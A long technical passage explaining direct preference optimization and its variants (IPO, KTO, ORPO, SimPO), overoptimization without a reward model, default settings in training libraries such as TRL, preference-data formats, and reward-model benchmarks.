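$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the sum, too large to compute, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF starts from a reward and searches for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the policy as given and solved for the reward:

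$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

This step depends on the reward being a single number per answer, because one equation could not recover separate rewards for accuracy and tone.

The term β log Z(x) is still unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Write ρ(y) for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two models. If y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one, then under the best policy

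$$P(y_w \succ y_l)=\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\beta\rho(y_l)\big)$$

The last step puts the model in training in place of the unknown best policy and fits it to the labels, just as developers fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\beta\rho(y_l)\big)$$

The language model now also serves as a reward model that gives each answer the score βρ(y). Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form excludes no reward function that matters, provided that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt are interchangeable here, and exactly one in each interchangeable group has this form.

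At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the predicted preference is 50 per cent. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the gap between the log-ratios is ln 4, or 1.39, and the prediction rises only to 53 per cent. With the same β, a prediction of 73 per cent requires a gap of 10, which means that the ratio of the two probabilities must grow 22,000-fold. In answers of 100 tokens, even a small change per token produces this growth, with each token of the chosen answer becoming 5 per cent more likely and each token of the rejected answer 5 per cent less likely.

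### What the derivation leaves open

The cancellation requires a difference between rewards but not the logistic curve. For any other link function F, −log F(βρ(y_w) − βρ(y_l)) is an equally valid loss, and choosing the normal curve would give a version of DPO based on Thurstone's Case V. Rafailov and colleagues called the Bradley–Terry model "a popular choice" and derived a second loss for rankings of several answers. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) derives one for comparisons in which labellers can call two answers equal.

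The KL penalty is replaceable too. Let u be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let the penalty be the average of some convex function f(u) over the reference model's answers. Wherever the best policy gives an answer positive probability,

$$r(x,y)=\beta f'(u)+c(x)$$

and c(x) cancels as before. KL divergence corresponds to f(u) = u log u, which leads back to DPO. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one, corresponds to f(u) = −log u and gives a noticeably different loss. Suppose the rewards of two answers differ by 2, β is 0.1, and the chosen answer keeps its original probability. DPO's formula then divides the rejected answer's probability by 485 million, and the formula for the opposite direction divides it by 21.

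*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the choice of divergence as a trade-off between concentrating on a few answers and covering many. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, mentions a chi-squared penalty that has been proved robust to overoptimization.

DPO made one default, the KL penalty, harder to drop. Under PPO, a developer can set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero and still train, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their experiments. In DPO, setting β to zero makes the loss equal to ln 2 for every possible model, so training has no effect.

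### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They varied β but kept the same link function and divergence.

In the DPO paper's first experiment, a version of GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The classifier also labelled the training data (six pairs for each of 25,000 openings), always choosing the more positive text. Across 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence from the reference model. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version optimized the true reward under the same objective as DPO, so the difference must come from how well each algorithm optimizes, and it is not evidence that the objective is right.

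For the second task, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, learned to summarize Reddit posts by training on comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. Two people judging the same DPO and PPO summaries agreed 65 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often.

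The third task used Anthropic's conversations and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the chosen replies in the data. It did about as well as best-of-128, which samples 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with RLHF was weak on this task because the researchers used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. They had tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to beat the pretrained model from which they had built their DPO version.

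DPO achieved these results with almost no tuning. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned it.

One baseline raised the log-probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, but it had no equivalent of the logistic curve, which shrinks the updates from a pair once the model ranks it correctly. Given the Reddit posts, the trained model wrote the word "when" over and over. Some limit on the updates therefore seems necessary, though the logistic curve is only one way to provide it.

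### Certain preferences and the IPO loss

The logistic curve reduces the push on a pair but never stops it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a Google DeepMind study that first circulated in 2023, argued that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. If a share q of labellers prefers one answer to another, DPO's loss on that pair is lowest when the gap between the log-ratios is

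$$\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At β = 0.1, fitting a 90 per cent preference with DPO requires the natural log of the ratio between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities to rise by about 22, which means the ratio itself must grow 3.5 billion-fold. A 99 per cent preference requires a rise of about 46. A certain preference requires an infinite rise, so the rejected answer's probability has to fall to zero. Raising β to 1 reduces the 22 to 2.2, but the rise required for a certain preference remains infinite.

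People rarely agree completely on which of two answers is better, but preference datasets often record complete agreement because each pair has few labels. If 80 per cent of labellers would choose A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with only one label always shows complete agreement. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that when no answer appears in more than one pair, minimizing DPO's loss always drives the gap in implicit reward between the two answers in every pair to infinity, at any β.

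Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explained why RLHF may be more robust to this failure than DPO, even though its reward models train on the same labels with the same logistic loss. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty has only a finite reward to counteract. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental protection, but developers can still stop training early. According to *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), DPO's gap grows at most about as fast as the logarithm of training time. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000. The length of training therefore helps to determine how far the model moves, as it did when Gao and colleagues trained with PPO.

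Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to what the objective rewards. They wrote a general version that maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) minus the usual KL penalty, where Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds. This function increases more when a win rate rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent (by 0.70) than when it rises from 50 to 60 per cent (by 0.41).

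Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q and so maximizes the win rate itself. The best policy then separates two answers by the difference between their average win rates, divided by β. For labelled pairs this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, a 148-fold change in the ratio of probabilities. If the gap exceeds 5, minimizing the loss reduces it. When labellers disagree about a pair, their targets of 5 and −5 average to a smaller target.

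| Share preferring the chosen answer | Gap under DPO, β = 0.1 | Gap under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO drops the logistic curve but keeps the KL penalty. Less obviously, it still gives each answer a single score, which is its average win rate against the alternatives. If three answers beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, they all get the same score, so methods designed for cyclic preferences have to work differently.

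The paper's evidence consists of toy problems with two to four possible answers and no language model. In one example with three answers, each pair was labeled once, with A preferred to B and C, and B preferred to C. DPO always chose A by the end of training, whatever the value of β, while IPO chose almost evenly among the three when β was large. The experiment confirms the algebra but does not show how often the problem arises in a large network trained for one pass over its data.

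### KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Three further methods from 2024 changed other parts of DPO. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, questioned the need for pairs. Companies can easily collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers, while comparisons are scarcer and cost more. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO's loss for an answer y is

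$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho(y)-z))\big]\ \text{if desirable},\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-\rho(y)))\big]\ \text{if undesirable}$$

The reference point z is the current KL divergence from the reference model, and the two λ weights set how much good and bad examples count.

KTO also uses the logistic curve, but to describe how much a person values an answer rather than how often a person chooses it. Prospect theory's own curve raises gains and losses to a power, typically 0.88. This made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced that curve with the logistic function, which has a similar S-shape.

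This change makes KTO treat bad labels differently from DPO. When DPO's scores contradict a pair's label by 5 points, the pair gets 99 per cent of the maximum weight in the training update. When KTO scores an example labelled desirable 5 points below the reference point, the example gets under 3 per cent of the maximum weight. KTO therefore largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the model's scores, much as the 10 per cent error term did in 2017. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but it also means that correct labels do little to fix the model's worst errors.

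KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though its training data came from splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. It also matched DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer good examples. With a strong enough pretrained model, it worked without prior instruction tuning, which DPO needed for its best results.

As a simpler baseline in the same paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, then trained on this fixed data with a version of PPO's limited updates. This method has no Bradley–Terry model and no learned reward, yet it performed as well as DPO on six of seven models. None of the methods improved much on instruction tuning alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which makes the tie less impressive. DPO was clearly better on the largest model, which had 30 billion parameters.

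ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) removes the reference model and merges preference training with instruction tuning. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\pi(y_w|x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\Big)$$

The first term is ordinary next-token training on the chosen answer. The second term compares the two answers' odds, p/(1−p), where p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and applying the logistic function to the log of their ratio gives 60 per cent. ORPO has no KL penalty, though the next-token term also discourages the model from drifting into unnatural text.

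SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) also drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so that length alone doesn't change the score, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens. The margin γ makes SimPO inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model, although surveys usually list it under that model. SimPO still uses the logistic function, but only as a convenient shape for a loss and no longer as a theory of how people choose. With γ = 1 and two equally good answers, the formula gives each a 27 per cent chance of beating the other, when the two chances should add up to 100 per cent.

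| Method | Feedback | Role of the logistic function | Score for an answer | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Chance of preferring an answer | Log-ratio times β | Yes |
| IPO | Pairs | None (squared loss) | Log-ratio | Yes |
| KTO | Single ratings | Value of a gain or loss | Log-ratio | Yes |
| ORPO | Pairs | Shape of the loss | Log-odds per token | No |
| SimPO | Pairs | Shape of the loss, with a margin | Log-probability per token | No |

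Across the five methods, the curve, the kind of feedback and the penalty changed, but every method still gives each answer a single score.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

The 2023 DPO paper ended by asking how overoptimization would appear in a method with no separate reward model, and pointed to a slight late decline in its own conversation results. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, took up the question. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. If m is β times the gap between the log-ratios, the losses were −log σ(m) for DPO, (m − 1)² for IPO and max(0, 1 − m) for a hinge loss called SLiC. (Written this way, IPO's target gap at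 β = 0.1 is 10 instead of 5.)

The experiment compared the logistic loss with two alternatives while holding the rest of the method fixed, including the pairs, the reference model and the score. The founding experiments of RLHF had not done this.

With every loss function, win rates rose with divergence from the reference model and then fell. In the runs with the weakest constraint on divergence, the model performed best after only a quarter of the data, so the decline began long before it had seen any pair twice. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO, d(a − b log d), also fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

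DPO and the hinge loss performed similarly. IPO overoptimized less, and hardly at all with the largest model. The similarity between DPO and the hinge loss complicates Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' explanation, because the hinge loss stops widening the gap once m reaches 1 and so never drives it toward infinity. Unlike the other two, IPO narrows the gap when it grows too large, which may be why it overoptimizes less. IPO also ended closer to the reference model at the same β, but β has a different meaning in each loss, so this comparison is less informative than the shapes of the curves.

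Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. A developer who tracked only these usual training measurements would have missed the decline and would not have known when to stop training.

Part of the cause is that all three losses constrain only the ratio between two answers' probabilities and ignore everything else the model might write. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one label for A over B, one for B over A and none for C. DPO's loss is equally low for a model that gives A and B half the time each and for one that almost always gives C. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already made this objection to IPO, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues noted in an appendix that their solution is not unique when the data leaves out answers that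 the model could give. The 2024 study tested whether training drifts this way by training a small network on a single pair of short sequences. Under all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, and both the chosen and the rejected sequence became less likely.

In the summarization runs, the probability of the chosen summaries also fell while win rates were still improving. Quality suffered only when that probability fell too far.

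PPO applies the KL penalty to answers the model has just written, including kinds of answer no labeller has seen, whereas DPO doesn't sample answers from the model during training. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during the training that leads to it. They describe a hybrid method that adds to DPO's loss a KL penalty on newly generated answers, which restores some of the sampling that DPO had made unnecessary.

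### Comparing the variants with each other

By 2026 researchers had proposed more than twenty variants of DPO. They usually presented experiments in which the new variant performed best, but independent comparisons have been less favourable.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It trained each one five times with different random seeds, to separate real differences from luck, and corrected its significance threshold for the number of comparisons. DPO averaged 49.8 per cent, and no variant scored significantly higher. Only SimPO differed significantly, scoring lower at 38.2 per cent. The study estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the broader training approach and 50 for model size, and concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO.

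The result rules out large gains better than small ones. DPO's scores varied by about 2.3 points between runs, so with five runs per method, a variant needed to lead by roughly six points to pass the corrected threshold. The test would probably have missed a real improvement of two or three points, which many developers would want.

SimPO's poor result may also depend on its settings. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why SimPO's β and γ are difficult to set and proposes a replacement with one setting, which the developer calculates from the data. SimPO can lose badly in a comparison that doesn't tune it carefully, whereas years of use have shown which values of β work for plain DPO. This helps anyone choosing a method today, but the advantage comes partly from DPO's popularity and not only from its loss function.

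*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates how researchers often come to choose DPO. Before the main experiments, the researchers compared DPO with IPO, KTO, ORPO and one other variant on two tasks that involved writing Amazon reviews in a particular user's style. None beat DPO consistently and some did noticeably worse, so the researchers used DPO for all later experiments. They did at least run a new comparison, though it was small and scored the reviews largely by their overlap with the user's real ones.

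## How code libraries, data formats and textbooks carry the defaults

Most people who train a model on preferences install a library, download a dataset and follow a guide, all of which contain choices made by others, rather than first deriving a loss function. The most downloaded open library for this work is TRL, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. TRL still uses the logistic loss and the single reward by default, but one of its main trainers now leaves out the KL penalty.

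### From OpenAI's code to TRL

OpenAI published the code for Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, and other developers later used it as a standard to match. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes rebuilding it, which the engineers thought worthwhile because the original was "very well-evaluated and benchmarked". By then the original was hard to run because OpenAI had lost or corrupted part of the data, and the program worked on only one type of rented machine, with eight large graphics processors. The new version reproduced the original learning curves almost exactly on the style tasks.

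The engineers had to match many details that papers omit or get wrong. Stiennon and colleagues' paper left a square root out of the formula for the reward model's starting weights, though their code included it. Another detail was dividing by the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Without this division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. Someone who made that mistake while testing the KL penalty could easily have blamed the penalty. Copying working code is therefore sensible, but it also copies choices that nobody has compared with an alternative.

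TRL dates from early 2020. A copy of its older PPO settings on Hugging Face turns on Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller, with a starting coefficient of 0.2 and a target of 6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues had used that target only for descriptive text, but TRL applied it to every task unless the user changed it.

In 2024 TRL gained a second PPO trainer. Its release notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3*, describe it as "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation". Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, as of August 2026, lists a fixed default coefficient of 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for summarizing Reddit posts. The default answer length is 53 tokens, about right for such a summary and too short for most chat replies. The default coefficient thus moved from one OpenAI project's value to another's, and the difference is large. If the reward model's scores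 are on the logistic scale, a divergence of 10 nats subtracts 2 points at a coefficient of 0.2, a gap at which labellers would prefer the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. At 0.05 it subtracts half a point, which corresponds to 62 per cent.

The guide to this trainer also tells users that the reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, "should keep going up" if training works as intended. Checking for this increase is a good way to catch broken code, but it can't detect overoptimization.

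Other libraries adopted the same parts in different forms. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, has an adaptive controller whose documentation, *AdaptiveKLController*, still cites Ziegler and colleagues and links to OpenAI's 2019 source file. The controller has no default values, so the user must supply the starting coefficient, the target and the speed of adjustment. verl, a library that can train very large models, offers both a fixed and an adaptive controller but, according to its *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, leaves the penalty off by default. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which compares nine libraries, OpenRLHF supports PPO and three other reinforcement-learning algorithms, but only DPO for preference pairs. LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for training models with little code, runs PPO and its preference methods through TRL.

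### A default that changed

The 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that developers often use with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The original version included a KL penalty, as did early versions of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. By version 0.22.1, from 2025, Hugging Face had set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 by default, because several studies had found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO and other developers had commonly stopped using it.

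Here new experiments did change a default, and the change also saved money. The *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* for Unsloth, a training tool built on TRL, says that with β at 0 the tool doesn't load a reference model, so training uses less memory and runs faster. Even if the penalty had improved results, the improvement would have had to justify the extra memory and time.

The GRPO guide still describes the algorithm as keeping the model close to the reference policy, although nothing in the loss does so under the default settings. PPO's limit on each update also has no effect by default, because TRL makes only one update per batch of answers and the limit takes effect from the second update on. To limit drift, a default run therefore relies mainly on a small learning rate and on the user stopping in time. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty in 2022, PPO's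 limit was still slowing the model's drift.

Libraries set different defaults for the same algorithm. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the KL penalty is off by default, but users should turn it on for GRPO. In June 2026, EasyDeL, another open library, still set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04 by default, the value in the *DeepSeekMath* paper. The libraries also offer several ways to estimate the KL divergence, and these estimates have errors of their own.

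| Trainer | KL penalty by default | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, PPO (older version) | Adaptive, from 0.2, target 6 nats | `init_kl_coef`, `target` |
| TRL, PPO (August 2026) | Fixed at 0.05 | `kl_coef` |
| TRL, DPO (August 2026) | β = 0.1 | `beta` |
| TRL, GRPO (June 2026) | None | `beta` |
| TorchRL 0.8, adaptive controller | User must choose | `init_kl_coef`, `target`, `horizon` |
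| verl, PPO | Off; 0.001 if turned on | `use_kl_in_reward` |
| verl, GRPO | Off, with advice to turn it on; 0.001 | `use_kl_loss` |
| EasyDeL, GRPO (June 2026) | 0.04 | `beta` |

### What it takes to replace each default

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers 15 losses. The default, "sigmoid", is the original DPO loss based on the Bradley–Terry model. The default β of 0.1 comes from the DPO paper, where it was barely tuned. The reference model is the starting model unless the user supplies another. Setting `loss_type="ipo"` replaces the logistic loss with IPO's squared loss, and setting `f_divergence_type="forward_kl"` reverses the direction of the KL divergence. Another loss allows for some wrong labels, at a rate the user chooses, much as Christiano and colleagues' error term did in 2017.

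Switching the loss by changing one word doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. β means something different in each loss, but it stays at 0.1 unless the user changes it too. Someone who tries IPO with DPO's β may conclude that IPO is worse when only the setting is wrong.

TRL's trainer for reward models offers less choice. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the logistic loss on the gap between two scores, with an optional term that keeps the average score near zero. Trying Thurstone's normal curve means writing a new loss function, which takes a few lines because PyTorch can already compute the logarithm of the normal curve.

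The single reward is much harder to remove. A GRPO user can supply several reward functions, but the trainer adds their outputs, with weights if the user sets them. If one function gives a point for a correct answer and another gives a point for the right layout, a correct answer in the wrong layout scores the same as a wrong answer in the right layout. When the reward comes from a trained network, the trainer loads it with exactly one output. OpenAI's 2019 code also used a single output. Keeping such qualities separate during optimization requires changing the training algorithm as well as the settings.

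The difficulty of changing code may help explain why the single reward lasts, but it can't explain much about why the logistic curve does. The curve remains the default in TRL's DPO trainer even though users can replace it by changing one word.

### One chosen answer and one rejected answer

Most of these trainers need data in a particular form. For DPO, each record has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. Anthropic used the same two labels in the comparisons it released in 2022, where each record consists of a chosen and a rejected version of a conversation.

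The workers also rated how strongly they held each preference. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that they used an eight-point scale, with no midpoint for a tie. Anthropic's public files omit these ratings and the identity of the worker who gave each one, so nobody outside the company can recover them.

UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of about 64,000 prompts, originally had much more detailed labels than the preference pairs made from it. Each prompt has answers from four language models, and GPT-4 rated every answer on several qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. To make pairs, developers usually take the answer with the highest overall rating and match it with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Suppose the four ratings are 9, 8, 8 and 3. The four answers allow six comparisons, one of them a tie, but this method keeps only one. It may be 9 against 8 or 9 against 3, and the pair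 records only which answer was rated higher. DPO therefore treats a one-point difference the same as a six-point difference.

The original ratings are still public, but the version with pairs is the easiest to use. TRL's introductory DPO example and the example in EasyDeL's *Reward Model Training* both download that version. Even if a dataset keeps extra columns, TRL's DPO trainer removes unused ones by default.

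The missing details limit which alternatives a researcher can test.

| Detail left out | What it would show | Method that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings or strength of preference | How much better the chosen answer is | Regression on ratings, or a loss with margins |
| Ties | When two answers seem equally good | A Bradley–Terry model with ties |
| Labeller's identity | Whether people disagree with one another | Separate scores for each person or group |
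| Repeated labels for one pair | What share of people prefer each answer | A direct check of predicted win rates |
| Every pair among three or more answers | Whether preferences form cycles | A model without fixed scores |

A margin shows how a graded label could enter the loss. Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, used the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})-m\big)$$

where m is larger when the labeller's preference is stronger. Suppose the chosen answer already leads by 2 points. With m = 0, training widens the gap with a push of 0.12, but with m = 3 the push is 0.73. Older documentation from Hugging Face shows how to do this in TRL by adding a column with the difference between two ratings. The calculation is a single subtraction, but it is impossible once the ratings have gone.

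Without annotator identities, two different situations can look the same. Suppose short answers win 70 per cent of comparisons. Perhaps everyone picks short answers 70 per cent of the time, or perhaps 70 per cent of people always pick them and the rest always pick long ones. Distinguishing these cases requires at least two labels known to come from the same person, because a person's two choices will match 58 per cent of the time in the first case and always in the second. In the second case, a model that learned about the split could give different answers to different users, while a single averaged score would favour short answers for everybody.

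Some datasets record more than which of two answers people preferred. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has separate human ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and a later addition records which of two answers people preferred and by how much. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the answer ratings of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to a survey about their backgrounds. Researchers can use it to fit scores for different people or reduce it to ordinary pairs. But it covers about 8,000 conversations, far fewer than the number of prompts in UltraFeedback.

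Keeping a worker's rating costs almost nothing, but collecting several labels for the same pair is expensive. With a budget of 60,000 labels, a developer can label 60,000 pairs once or 20,000 pairs three times. The wider coverage may well be better for training a reward model.

Teams that buy data also benefit from keeping to a format they already know. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 in which the supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer needs working training code before the first batch arrives, because data that doesn't fit the existing pipeline is often out of date before anyone can use it. He adds that many new teams avoid collecting human data and use either AI-generated labels or a ready-made reward model, whose scores are already fitted.

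TRL does include methods for other kinds of feedback. KTO takes single ratings, and Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* covers another method that needs no pairs. Both are in TRL's experimental section, where the code isn't guaranteed to stay stable.

### Teaching the derivation

1Cademy's course page *Empirical Reward Model Loss Formula using Bradley-Terry Model*, for the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, says that a reward model "is trained by minimizing" the Bradley–Terry loss. This accurately describes common practice, but a student who reads it as a definition may not realise that the formula depends on a choice of link function.

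Longer books include more caveats. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls reward minus a KL penalty the "reference implementation" and says that most RLHF systems still used the penalty in 2026. He derives the best policy under the penalty and provides code for estimating the divergence. He also covers alternatives, such as mixing in pretraining data and adding margins to the reward model's loss, and says that many other techniques appear in one model and vanish from the next. He thinks developers often need these techniques to stabilize an experimental setup that they can later simplify. The KL penalty has remained useful while more elaborate methods were adopted and dropped, which supports keeping it as a default, but a method also survives more easily when every library already includes it.

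*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) derives DPO and then shows its implementation in TRL. Later parts of the chapter cover common pitfalls, how to choose β, and when each variant of DPO fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, presents RLHF as control with a KL penalty and derives DPO from the solution. Later sections cover failure modes and what the theory leaves open.

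Teaching usually starts with the logistic curve, a single reward and a KL penalty, which is understandable because they lead from a preference pair to a working loss in about a page of algebra. Students then meet the alternatives as departures from that result. Nobody seems to have measured how much this order affects what students later build, so textbooks are better evidence of what counts as standard than of why it became standard.

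### The case for shared tools

Shared code can also help researchers question a default. TRL includes 15 losses, so a researcher can change only the loss and keep the model, data and optimizer fixed. That experiment is missing from the early RLHF papers. If each loss had its own program, the comparison would be harder to trust, because a difference in results might come from a temperature setting or a mistake in handling blank tokens rather than from the loss.

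Standard tools also make it easier to start. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* presents trlX, a library inspired by TRL, as a way to focus on the main choices in reinforcement learning instead of rewriting the code for distributed training. TRL can run on one graphics processor. Its developers also check that their trainers work, which a researcher who wrote everything from scratch would have to do alone. In a test of the PPO trainer on a model with 1 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for the model before PPO.

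Popularity partly determines which methods get the most dependable code. TRL 1.0, released in March 2026, had more than 75 methods. DPO, GRPO and the reward-model trainer were stable, while ORPO and KTO were experimental. Hugging Face promotes a method to stable when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. This is reasonable for a small team, but it resembles the feedback in Arthur's model, since stable code attracts more users and more users help keep it stable.

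Changing a default has also become riskier. The training tools Unsloth and Axolotl are built on TRL, and Hugging Face observes that changing a default setting could immediately cause problems for their users. Even so, TRL's maintainers have moved PPO to the experimental section and turned off GRPO's KL penalty by default. They can evidently abandon an old choice when enough developers have already done so.

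It is unclear how widely these defaults have spread. Hugging Face counted 3 million downloads of TRL a month, against about 102,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. But download counts include automatic installations, and verl had slightly more stars than TRL on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither measure covers the private code of the largest AI companies, so library defaults can explain more about university research and small companies than about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

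## How benchmarks and leaderboards reward the defaults

A developer who replaces the logistic curve or the single reward needs to know whether the change helped. Training a language model under each version and having people compare the answers is the most direct test, but it is slow and expensive, so most developers also rely on cheaper measures, mainly benchmarks for reward models and public leaderboards for finished language models. These measures share much of their design with preference training. Reward-model benchmarks store their items as chosen and rejected answers, and the best-known leaderboard calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula.

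### Testing a reward model on the order of its scores

Developers used to test reward models mainly on labels held back from preference datasets, where disagreement among labellers limits accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason. It pairs correct programs with buggy versions, refusals of dangerous requests with harmful answers, and good replies with polished replies to a slightly different question. The reward model scores each answer separately and is correct if the better answer scores higher, so random guessing would average 50 per cent. The best open model in the paper scored 89.0.

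*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the prompts are real users' questions that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

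In both versions, accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so doubling or cubing the scores leaves it unchanged. Suppose one reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1, while another scores them 20 and 10. Both models get the item right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the first predicts that 73 per cent of labellers would prefer the chosen answer, and the second predicts that all but about one in 22,000 would. Accuracy therefore cannot reveal a wrong link function or badly scaled scores. Correcting the probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to the data, would not improve the benchmark score.

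The format also excludes most evidence against using a single reward. A preference cycle needs at least three answers ranked against each other, so it cannot appear with two answers, or with one correct answer and three wrong ones when nobody ranks the wrong ones. Malik and colleagues also left out questions on which people reasonably differ, such as subjective matters in the safety section. In the section that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", they took all four answers from the same language model because it was unclear whether a poor answer that obeys the instruction is better than a good one that ignores it. A reward model has to make that trade-off whenever it reduces an answer to one number, but this section is designed not to test it.

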